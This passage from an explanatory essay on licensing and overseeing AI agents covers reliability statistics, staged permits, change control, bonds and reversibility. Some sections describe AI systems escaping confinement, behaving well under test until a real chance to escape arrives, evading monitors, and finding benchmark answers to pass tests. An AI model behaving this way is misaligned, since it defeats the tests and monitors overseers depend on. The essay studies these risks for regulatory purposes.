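A language model reads the record of each run, looks for violations of set rules and grades their severity. The most serious violation in a run counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of the airline tasks, and these violations had an average severity of 0.6, so its risk, the product of the two, was about 0.04. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models.

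Rabanser and colleagues keep this risk score out of their overall average, because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. The risk score itself has the same problem, since a hundred misnamed folders weighted at 0.25 count for more than twenty deleted databases weighted at 1. A licensor might also disagree with the weights. The researchers instruct the judging model to rate a leak of personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, then convert that rating to a weight of 0.5. If the grid agent emailed its list of households with ventilators to a contractor, the leak would probably count as half as bad as a deleted database.

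The licensor also has to decide what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an agent fails if it reaches a correct answer by unsound reasoning, and succeeds if it stops and asks for help because its reasoning is incomplete. The first rule is hard to apply because the reasoning an agent writes down may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. The second is easier to apply, but an agent could then score perfectly by referring everything to a human, so the licensor would need to limit referrals or count them separately.

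### How many faultless runs a licence needs

For the worst failures, the licensor wants to know that the rate is very low. If an agent fails with probability $q$ on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it completes $n$ runs without failing is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a faultless test:

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

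| Faultless runs | Failure rate that the test can rule out |
|---|---|
| 130 | above 2.3% |
| 3,000 | above 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | above 1 in a billion |

The first row is the number of runs for one model in the main τ-bench test, with five runs on each of 26 tasks. The last row corresponds to the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so no manufacturer demonstrates that it meets this target by flying. Aviation regulators also rely on analysis of the design, which works because engineers can trace how each component fails. Nobody can yet analyse a language model in that way.

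Showing that an agent's failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs if none fail and about 47,000 if one does.

Even one failure in 10,000 decisions may be too many. The utility's forty instances each make a decision every five minutes, or 11,520 a day in total, so that rate would mean slightly more than one failure a day. The same volume would let the utility collect evidence quickly. It could have the agent propose commands while human dispatchers continue to make the decisions, and it would have 30,000 proposals within three days.

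Unfortunately, those 30,000 proposals would be worth much less than the formula suggests, because agents violate its assumptions in several ways.

- **Runs are not independent.** The forty instances use the same model and see the same weather. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the correlation between the forty instances were 0.5, a standard statistical correction would reduce 30,000 runs to the equivalent of about 1,500, which can only rule out a failure rate above roughly one in 500.
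- **Use differs from the test.** Three mild days in May contain no ice storm. Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers normally calculate reliability for a known distribution of demands, but agents meet websites, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. This is less serious for the grid agent than for the home assistant.
- **The agent changes.** Thirty thousand runs of one version provide no direct evidence about the next.
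- **The test can be wrong.** Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, which is why Rabanser and colleagues used only 26. On GAIA, some agents found copies of the answers online, and a file containing the correct answer sat in a directory that the agent could open. Princeton has since closed these loopholes.
- **The agent may behave differently in a test.** More runs don't help with this, because the agent could behave well in all of them.

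### Agents that can recognise a test

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) built an argument on the last of these problems in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*. It concerns long-term planning agents, which are systems designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. The argument can be set out in five steps:

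1. An agent that maximises its reward over the long run does better if nobody can later withhold the reward or switch the agent off.
2. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind therefore has a reason to escape human control whenever it gets the chance.
3. A test either gives the agent a real chance to escape or doesn't.
4. If it does, the test is dangerous, because the agent may succeed.
5. If it doesn't, a capable agent may realise this and behave well until it gets a real chance. Safe and dangerous agents then behave in the same way, and the test reveals nothing.

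Cohen and colleagues conclude that a licensing test would come too late for sufficiently capable agents of this kind, so governments should not permit developers to build them and should control the resources needed to do so.

The fifth step requires an agent that can recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) examined this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by showing models records of conversations and tasks and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. On the scale used for discrimination above, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Models that are no longer the most capable can therefore recognise a test when asked, though noticing one unprompted and acting on it is harder.

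One reply is that tests do catch dangerous behaviour. Pan and colleagues list several recent cyber evaluations in which agents broke out of their confinement or used an open connection to affect real systems. These tests were informative but not safe, so they fit the fourth step quite well. They also show that a bad result reveals much more about an agent than a good one does.

A second reply is to test the controls instead of the agent's intentions. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) assume that a model may be trying to cause harm. A red team looks for the most effective attacks the model could make, and the researchers measure how many get past the monitors. An agent can't pass the test by behaving well. But the result is reliable only if the red team is about as inventive as the agent, and Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that plan much better than people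 do.

The most helpful reply for a licensor is that a test without a real chance to escape can still be informative about a deployment that offers no more chances than the test did, though it is uninformative about a deployment that offers a real one. If every command from the grid agent passes a check at the substation, and the agent has no other channel to the outside, assessors can reproduce those conditions in a simulator. They can't do this for a home assistant with a web browser. The argument is therefore stronger against licensing agents with broad access than against licensing in general. The confinement must also last as long as the licence, because an agent that plans over years could behave well for eleven months and use an opening in the twelfth.

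Present agents may also fall outside the class that Cohen and colleagues define. Developers first train language models to predict text, then reward them for completing tasks, most of which are short compared with the periods the argument concerns. This training may not produce a stable long-run goal, though longer tasks would make one more likely. A behavioural test can't settle whether a particular agent has such a goal, for the reasons Cohen and colleagues give, so they propose that regulators judge how dangerous an agent could be from the resources used to build it.

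### Certifying how much the user is involved

If a licensor can't predict everything an agent will do, it might at least limit how much the agent does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The paper's five levels, which the AI Agent Index also uses, describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

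To get one, the developer submits the agent to an independent body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. The developer also submits an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body then runs its own private tests.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing the level by varying how much help the agent gets:

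1. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, a person or another AI system joins as an approver, and the agent tries again.
3. The helper becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches the success rate.
4. The records of the helper's involvement determine the level.

This procedure doesn't clearly separate autonomy from competence, although Feng and colleagues argue that the two are independent. An incompetent agent that never asks for help would fail the first round and could get a low autonomy level, which implies that a user is closely involved in its work. But it would make its mistakes unsupervised. A licensor should test whether the agent stops and waits for approval, and measure its success rate separately.

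A certificate also can't guarantee that human oversight is useful. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will click "yes" without reading, and that a misaligned agent could take advantage of this. A level 4 certificate for the grid agent would provide little assurance if a dispatcher had to approve 11,520 commands a day. Oversight could work if the agent asked for approval only before cutting off an entire district, but then someone would have to test whether the agent reliably recognises commands that would do this.

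### Permits for a narrow task

Regulators already let some machines make dangerous decisions alone. They narrow the task to make behaviour easier to predict, and they allow independence in stages.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Reed and colleagues compared to a driving test for vehicles, requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, and names a company that must ensure the vehicle keeps meeting the standard. The regulator can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

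In California, a manufacturer of self-driving cars needs three permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles. The first allows testing with a safety driver, the second allows testing without one, and the third allows public use. The manufacturer must define the car's operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it can operate. If the domain excludes snow, the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the car can drive in snow, but the car must not drive itself in those conditions.

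Staged permits can't fully solve the problem of testing for rare failures. In April 2025, the department proposed revised rules that would require at least 50,000 test miles per stage for light vehicles. If a fleet drives that far without a crash, the test rules out a crash rate above about one per 17,000 miles. Americans drive nearly a hundred million miles for each road death. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Regulators therefore have to let vehicles onto the road before the evidence is complete, and keep collecting it.

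In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about twenty feet. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, but nobody had prepared the car for a person underneath it. Within weeks, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information. The permits allowed the department to stop the cars, although it hadn't predicted the failure when it issued them.

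In January 2026, Utah began a trial of a different kind of agent, allowing the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor's decision in each case. Doctronic's agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relaxes some of the usual rules. According to press reports from the launch, the system could renew about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. The trial excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse, ADHD drugs and injections from the start.

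The task is much narrower than practising medicine. A doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the system mainly has to check whether anything has changed that makes another supply unsafe. It refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

The trial also limits the system's independence at first. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the system can handle the class by itself. If all 250 are correct, the reviewers can rule out an error rate above about 1.2%. This check is useful for detecting a system that often makes mistakes, but showing that a dangerous interaction happens less than once in 1,000 renewals would take about 3,000 in a row without an error. Reviewing by class is sensible because success with blood-pressure drugs is weak evidence of success with antidepressants.

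Doctronic supported its case with an earlier comparison of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. The doctor may have been wrong in some of the four cases where they disagreed. But urgent care is a different task from renewal, and agreement with a doctor doesn't guarantee a good result for the patient. The reviewed renewals are therefore better evidence for this licence.

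| | Limits on the task | Before the system works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, vehicles | Locations and circumstances in the authorisation | Assessment against the self-driving standard |
| California, vehicles | Operational design domain | Testing with a driver, then without one |
| Utah, prescriptions | Listed drugs, renewals only | Doctors review 250 renewals per drug class |

The grid agent could follow the same path. For the first month it would only propose commands. Then it could shift load between districts in ordinary weather, and the licensor would extend the licence to storms after the agent had handled enough of them under supervision. This approach is harder to apply to the home assistant because people want it for the variety of things it can do. A licensor could still treat its riskiest functions separately, and require tests for payments but not for restaurant bookings.

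### When the agent changes

All this evidence concerns a particular agent at a particular time. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim about reliability is valid only for the exact configuration tested. If the deployer changes the prompt, model, tools or workflow, it should record the change and retest whatever the change could affect. Feng and colleagues would likewise require a new certificate after a change of tools or environment, with a faster procedure for minor updates.

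Small changes in reliability take many test runs to detect. If the old version of the grid agent fails on 1% of simulated shortages and the new one on 2%, the utility needs about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a hundred runs of each, it would usually miss the doubled failure rate.

An agent's behaviour can also drift without an update from its developer. For example, the agent may accumulate notes in its memory, or a website it relies on may change its format. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests at regular intervals. A licence that requires new tests only after an announced update would miss this drift.

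The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. High-risk systems include safety components in the electricity supply. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

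This exemption suits a forecasting model that updates its estimates every night within known limits, but it suits an agent less well because the provider would have to say in advance how the agent's behaviour might change as it fills its memory and encounters new tools. A provider that can't do this can't use the exemption. The provider may also be unable to tell when the agent's behaviour has changed enough to require a new assessment, since no single event marks the change.

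In 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to approve future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. In a "predetermined change control plan", the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

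The utility could use such a plan for its grid agent:

| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Monthly update of the demand forecast | Allowed if the agent passes 3,000 archived shortages without disconnecting a hospital |
| New wording in the prompt | Allowed after the same test, with a report to the licensor |
| New version of the underlying model | Supervised operation and a new assessment |
| New tool, such as access to the power market | New licence |

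This approach is a large improvement on India's rule for black-box trading software, which treats all changes of logic alike. But it works best when the party that writes the plan also controls the changes. The utility rents or downloads its model from a developer, so it can't describe in advance what the next version will do. It would need a contract that lets it keep the old version until the new one has passed.

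Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK in November 2026. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes the response from a forum of the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, the forum said that it expected firms to meet the applicable requirements before launch and to assess later product changes against them.

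Eight days later, the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed that Meta had amended its consumer terms after discussions, and said it would keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. The Information Commissioner's Office said Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting as the product develops. The Financial Conduct Authority stressed that its rules depend on what an agent does. For example, an assistant that explains a household's spending may later start to recommend loans, and its provider might then need authorisation as a credit broker.

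Muse needs permission only for activities that already require it, not a licence for the agent as a whole, and the monitoring arrangement is voluntary. But the regulators can deal with Meta, which decides when to release an update and can report it. Nobody has a comparable arrangement with the home assistant's owner, who can install a new model without telling anyone.

Legal 500 recommends that businesses specify in their contracts with agent suppliers which changes trigger a reassessment, such as access to a new category of data, a connection to another service or the removal of a confirmation step. A retailer might let an agent check the status of an order but require a separate assessment before it can request a refund.

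These triggers are practical because a supplier can easily tell when it has added a feature. However, they cover only what the agent can do, and its behaviour can change while its abilities stay the same. If a supplier replaces the underlying model but keeps the same tools, data and confirmation steps, none of the three examples applies, even though the agent may now interpret "cancel my order" differently. A contract should therefore also list a change of model as a trigger.

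The loan example also shows why reviewing an agent only when its product is updated can miss new behaviour. An agent with a web browser might compare loans and fill in an application because its user asked for help with an overdue bill. The supplier would not have released a new feature, and might learn only from the agent's records that it had started doing something that could require authorisation.

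## Establishing harm and reversing it

Suppose the grid agent cuts power to one district for three hours in March, and a butcher there loses his stock. The licensor has to decide whether to renew the licence for April, the regulator whether to fine the utility, and a court whether the utility owes the butcher money. Each needs a finding that the agent did harm. Without one, the licensor can judge the agent only by its popularity, a fine may punish the utility for bad luck, and the butcher has no claim.

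### Facts and judgements

Chandra and colleagues distinguish facts that hardware can attest from judgements that require an audit or a court-like process. A chip can attest which model ran, how much computation it used, and a few points of procedure, such as whether the agent called only permitted tools. Whether the agent harmed anyone is a judgement. The utility's chip could prove that the licensed model used 1.6 billion tokens in March, but not that the meat spoiled or that a human dispatcher would have spared the butcher's district.

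A city without a trusted judge could still authorise its agent every month, because that decision uses only the residents' contributions and the safety ceiling. But it couldn't hold anyone responsible for the results, because penalties and compensation require a trusted judgement of what happened.

A power cut is among the easiest harms to establish. Meters record when it began and ended, thousands of people notice at once, and nobody disputes that it happened. Harm from an agent that moderates an online forum is much harder to establish. Suppose the agent removes posts by one political group slightly too often. Each author sees only their own removal, and the pattern is visible only across thousands of decisions, perhaps months later. Members will still disagree about whether the agent was biased, because the group may have broken the rules more often. Chandra and colleagues rate grid allocation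 as fully attestable and community content moderation as not attestable, although they consider a forum's members an ideal electorate.

Harm is harder to establish on the grid than that rating suggests. In a shortage somebody has to go without power, so an outage doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong. An adjudicator has to compare the agent's choice with a reasonable one, and the districts will disagree about what was reasonable. The licensor can reduce this problem by writing a specific standard into the licence, such as that no clinic may lose power while a shopping centre keeps it. Software can check this from the switching log, without anyone having to judge whether the allocation was fair.

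### Challenging a finding

Because judges make mistakes, Chandra and colleagues treat a finding of harm as a claim that others can challenge. The butcher's case might go as follows:

1. An auditor examines the outage and proposes a finding that the agent caused harm.
2. The utility, or anyone else with evidence, has a fixed period in which to challenge it.
3. If someone does, the case goes on appeal to a slower and more trusted process, such as a tribunal.
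4. The finding that survives determines who pays.

Undisputed cases end at the second step, so the tribunal hears only the contested ones. But if a licence lasts a month and an appeal takes three, the authority has to decide on the licences for April, May and June before it knows what happened in March. It could hold the bond until the appeal ends, but it can't delay those licensing decisions. A short period for challenges also suits power cuts better than biased moderation, which people may not notice until the period is over.

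Where no credible judge exists, Chandra and colleagues use a scoring method that rewards people for honest reports by comparing each report with those of others. This could reveal what forum members really believe about their moderator. But honest reports can be wrong, so Chandra and colleagues let only an established finding, never popular sentiment, trigger the loss of a bond.

### The bond and the safe harbour

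Before the agent runs, the deployer posts a bond, which it forfeits if a finding of harm survives. In exchange it gets a safe harbour: as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits, the deployer can't lose more than the bond. With slightly simplified symbols, the deployer's payoff is

$$u = D(\pi - \Lambda H) - L(1 - I) - c$$

$D$ is 1 if the authority has authorised the run and 0 if it hasn't. $\pi$ is the benefit of operating the agent, $\Lambda$ is the bond, and $H$ is 1 if someone proves harm. $L$ is the deployer's uncapped liability outside the safe harbour, $I$ is 1 if the agent stayed within its limits, and $c$ is the cost of posting the bond.

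Suppose the benefit is 10, the bond is 50, the chance of proven harm is 5%, and posting the bond costs nothing. The expected liability is 2.5, so the utility can expect to keep 7.5. If residents can prove only half of these harms, the expected liability falls to 1.25 and the expected payoff rises to 8.75, although the agent is just as dangerous.

This affects whether the utility invests in safety. Suppose a backup controller that would prevent all these harms costs 2. The utility saves money by buying it if residents can prove every harm, but not if they can prove only half. The licensor could compensate by doubling the bond to 100. For a moderation agent whose victims can prove only one harm in fifty, the bond would have to rise from 50 to 2,500, which few deployers could post.

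The bond has other weaknesses as a way to compensate people:

- **It is a fixed sum.** If the outage does 500 in damage, the victims share 50 and bear the other 450 themselves. Raising the bond would help them, but the low cap is what attracts deployers to the scheme.
- **The deployer can lose it only once per period.** After one proven harm in March, a second costs the utility nothing more until April.
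- **It pays only declared opponents.** A victim gets a share only if they contributed against the agent beforehand. If the butcher supported the agent, or took no part, he gets nothing.

The rule about opponents could also distort the vote. The payment depends on the harm, not the size of the contribution, so a resident could pledge a token sum against the agent as insurance. Chandra and colleagues exclude this by assuming that nobody who benefits from the agent can count as harmed. But the butcher may reasonably expect to benefit in March and still lose his stock.

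When $D$ is 0, the benefit $\pi$ disappears from the formula, so an unauthorised run earns nothing. This assumes that something, such as the licensed chip, prevents evasion. If the utility could run the agent without permission and still earn 10, it would earn more than 7.5 on average whenever its expected outside liability was below 2.5. For example, a 2% chance of paying damages of 100 would leave it with 8 on average. Chandra and colleagues accept that the safe harbour needs a liability regime "with teeth" outside it. Such a regime would do little to deter the home assistant's owner, who is hard to find and has few assets.

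### Measuring reversibility

A finding of harm comes after the event, so its value depends on how much of the harm people can still put right. Pan and colleagues ask whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and measure this partly by the average time taken to detect it and to repair it. A licensor would also want to know what the repair costs and who bears the loss until then. The entries below are illustrative.

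| Fault | Time to detection | Time to repair | Cost of repair | Who bears the loss meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent cuts off the wrong district | Minutes | Minutes | Low | Residents and shops |
| Grid agent applies the wrong tariff | Weeks, when bills arrive | Days | Refunds and staff time | Overcharged customers |
| Grid agent emails out its register of ventilator users | Possibly never | No repair exists | No sum is enough | The households |
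| Home assistant pays a fraudulent invoice | Days | Weeks, if the bank recovers the money | Fees and the owner's time | The owner |

An action can be irreversible even if the error is corrected quickly. A mistaken power cut is over in minutes, but someone on a ventilator may have died by then. Charging customers the wrong tariff takes weeks to correct, yet it is more reversible because a refund with interest nearly restores their position.

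Undoing an action also differs from compensating for it. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent (or whoever it acts for) can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of the agent's actions may meet the first condition without meeting the others. Compensation uses a further action, such as a refund, to reach a state that the agent, or whoever it acts for, accepts as equivalent.

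Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The examples for the grid agent in the last column are not theirs.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act alone | Read a meter |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the recorded state | Act, then notify | Edit a private forecast file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Order reserve power that the seller will cancel for a fee |
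| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Cut off a district |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone | Email the register to a contractor |

R3 includes any change to a physical state or the availability of a service, so it covers nearly every switching command the grid agent sends. Chandra and colleagues rate grid allocation as fully reversible. The city can change its allocation within minutes, but residents can't get back the hours they spent without power. A licensor could divide the class, for instance by treating a short outage as compensable at a fixed hourly rate if no household in the district depends on medical equipment.

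People will also disagree about which class an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents use. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, and gave 148 ratings. Only 75 matched the original label, and 67 were stricter. The disagreements were over questions such as whether outsiders might have noticed a change. One co-author's AI-assisted review can't show which label was right, but a licence that permits "reversible actions" without defining them would be open to the same disputes.

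The class can also depend on circumstances that the agent doesn't control. *Revisable by Design* (2026) describes a "reversibility ratio" for a task, determined by the task's tools and known before the agent starts. Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests suggest that the tools alone don't determine it. When they closed a tab with unsaved text in a simple form and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari didn't. All three lost unsaved text in a more elaborate editor.

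### How often agents do something irreversible

The best-known measurement is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API and had its model, Claude, classify each one from its context. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

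A small percentage of calls can affect many tasks. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. In practice, such calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The overall percentages don't show whether people were watching the irreversible actions.

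The sample also covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and almost half of it is software engineering, where people can often test and restore their work. Anthropic saw each call in isolation, so it couldn't detect harm that arises from a sequence of calls. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests or simulations.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads, which doesn't show whether agents called the tools. Many of the tools that change something only edit files, and people can often undo those edits. In Waghmare and Sufi's November registry, 115 of the 536 tools (21%) have the label "irreversible".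 This is a share of the tools available, and agents may rarely call most of them.

None of these studies counted how often people reversed an agent's actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that deployments record the number of tasks attempted and the number that people corrected, reversed or abandoned. A licensor could make these records a condition of renewal, so that it would know how reversible the agent's mistakes had been without relying on a label.

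### Rolling back

Engineers use two main techniques to undo an agent's work in software. One is to save a checkpoint and return to it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and its environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. The second technique is to reverse the steps one at a time. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate "undo agent" to reverse.

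Both techniques can destroy work that other people have done since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, after which another writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's change in all four versions of the test. A more careful procedure that merged the two sets of changes removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's. When both had changed the same line, the procedure stopped and left the file alone. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table. These were small artificial tests, but a billing database that many clerks use has the same problem on a larger scale.

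A backup can restore software, but it can't undo an agent's effects on the rest of the world. The utility can restore the grid agent's files to their state at nine o'clock, but any email the agent sent at ten has still gone out. The restored agent may even repeat a payment that its files no longer show, unless a separate record prevents this. Reversing the agent's actions works somewhat better. The utility can reconnect a district, for example, although the butcher's meat will already have thawed. Many reversals also need someone else's consent, such as the seller's consent to a refund.

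### Actions that nobody can undo

A fine may deter the utility from cutting off a hospital, but it can't help a patient who has already died. For irreversible actions, the main controls therefore have to work in advance:

- **Refusal.** A monitor blocks certain commands, such as one that disconnects a hospital, while the agent keeps its other powers.
- **Case-by-case approval.** A dispatcher decides each time whether the agent may cut off a whole district.
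- **Prohibition.** The agent never gets the tool, or the licensor issues no licences for that kind of agent. Chandra and colleagues exclude weapons and all other irreversible physical action from their scheme.

Irreversibility alone is a poor reason to ask a person to approve an agent's action. A thank-you note to a customer can't be unsent, for example, but it can do little harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore sorts actions by possible damage as well as by reversibility. Rules that forbid an action apply first, then rules that allow one, and a person decides the remaining cases. This is meant to keep approval requests few enough that people don't approve them by reflex.

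Approval is a weak safeguard even when people are paying attention. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions shown in permission prompts, depending on how the permission system worked. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but 24% when the prompt stated what the action would accomplish together with the earlier steps. They also approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests (86% compared with 92%). Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from organising that information around consequences was too small to establish with 80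 participants.

A typical participant took 33 seconds per decision with the better prompt, twice as long as with the ordinary one. At that speed, reviewing all 11,520 of the grid agent's daily commands would take about 106 hours of work a day. If only 0.8% of the commands needed approval, the review would take about 50 minutes. Approval is therefore practical for rare actions that a dispatcher can understand. But a reviewer who lets through a quarter of the unsafe requests isn't enough to protect a hospital, so the monitor should refuse commands that could endanger one.

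Refusal works as a safeguard only if doing nothing is safe, which isn't always true of the grid. If demand exceeds supply and the monitor refuses every disconnection, the whole network may fail. The licence therefore has to specify the order in which districts lose power during a shortage.

### Small harms that add up

A licensor who checks only irreversible actions faces an objection: many small harms, each of them reversible, can add up to one that isn't.

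Sometimes a series of harmless steps leads to a single irreversible one, as when the grid agent reads its register and then emails a contractor. A check on that last step is enough if it accounts for the earlier ones. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this by tracing where each file's contents came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%.

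The objection is stronger when no single step is irreversible. Suppose the grid agent cuts power to the butcher's district for twenty minutes every afternoon. Each outage ends, and the butcher can claim for each day's losses, but after a year he has closed his shop and no single outage caused the closure.

How far an agent's harms accumulate depends partly on how quickly they are repaired. If an agent causes $r$ harms a day, and each takes $T$ days to find and repair, then on average $rT$ harms are outstanding at any time. An agent that overcharges 30 households a day leaves 1,800 households overcharged if the utility takes 60 days to correct each error, and 60 if it takes two days. If every harm is fully repaired, the backlog stays at that level however long the agent runs.

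Repairs are rarely complete, though. A refund doesn't help a household that has already missed its rent, and the harm that remains after each repair adds up. Reversibility is still useful despite this objection, but the licensor has to track totals for each person or district as well as classify single actions. The licence could limit how many times a year the agent may cut off any one district. A monitor can enforce that limit by refusing further disconnections once the district reaches it.

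Totals for one agent aren't enough to establish harm that many agents cause together. Suppose thousands of home assistants each book tables at several restaurants and cancel all but one booking an hour before dinner. Each assistant's log would contain only two or three cancellations a week, and every cancellation frees a table, but together the cancellations could put a small restaurant out of business.

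## When affected people can authorise an agent

The restaurant owner can complain about the cancelled bookings, but nobody asked her before the assistants started making bookings. Participatory authorisation would give people like her a vote. Besides meeting the requirements for an ordinary licence, someone must be able to determine who belongs to the community, the community must have standing to decide, there must be real disagreement, and the decisions must recur.

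### Four conditions for a vote

The grid agent most clearly affects people who buy electricity from the city's utility, but it also affects commuters whose offices in the city lose power, and it may affect a neighbouring town that depends on the same line. Someone has to decide which of these people can vote before the first vote is held, because a vote on eligibility would itself need a list of eligible voters. There is no workable boundary in the restaurant owner's case, because thousands of unconnected people own the assistants, which could affect any business that takes bookings.

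Standing is the right to make the decision. Members of an online forum can decide which agent moderates it, since the forum is theirs. A city's residents have no such right over a privately owned utility until a law or a contract gives it to them. Chandra and colleagues see three ways to introduce a vote. A regulator can require one for certain agents, a cooperative or municipality can adopt one because its members want it, or an AI lab can use a reduced version as an internal checkpoint. The internal version has no outside voters, so it hardly counts as participation.

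A vote is useful for questions on which residents can reasonably disagree, such as whether the agent should spare shops or homes during a shortage. No engineer can settle that for them. But an assessor can answer a factual question, such as whether the agent misreads a type of meter, much better than a vote can.

If an agent's decisions recur, a mistaken vote does damage for only one licence period, and residents can judge the agent by what it did last month. An agent that negotiates the sale of the city's power station acts once, so residents would have no record to judge it by and could not correct a mistaken vote after the sale.

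### Ostrom on shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades researching when people who share a resource can govern it themselves. She studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, where one person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. Electricity in a shortage is similar.

Economists had long predicted that users would ruin shared resources unless a government took control of the resources or someone divided them into private property. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, accepted this prediction for users who can't communicate effectively, but reported that it doesn't hold in many communities.

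Her best comparison comes from Nepal, where farmers govern some irrigation systems and the government runs others. In data on 150 systems, the farmers' systems were in better condition, delivered more water and produced more crops, after allowing for environmental differences. The form of governance explained more than the terrain, the size of the system or the number of farmers. The farmers' systems did better even though they were built with mud, trees and stones, while foreign aid paid for better engineering on government systems. The data are observational, so farmers may have organised themselves where cooperation was already easier.

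Laboratory studies support the same conclusion. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), noted that simply letting participants talk reduces overuse, contrary to game theory. According to *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), groups in her experiments reached 37% efficiency without communication and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions.

Ostrom listed conditions that make self-government more likely. Several of them look worse for the grid agent than for a canal (the entries in the table are illustrative):

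| Condition | Farmers on a canal | Residents and the grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, reliable indicators of the resource's state | They can see the water | They notice outages but can't read a switching log |
| Heavy dependence on the resource | Their harvest depends on it | They need power but rarely lose it |
| A shared understanding of how it works | They built the canal | Hardly anyone knows how the agent chooses |
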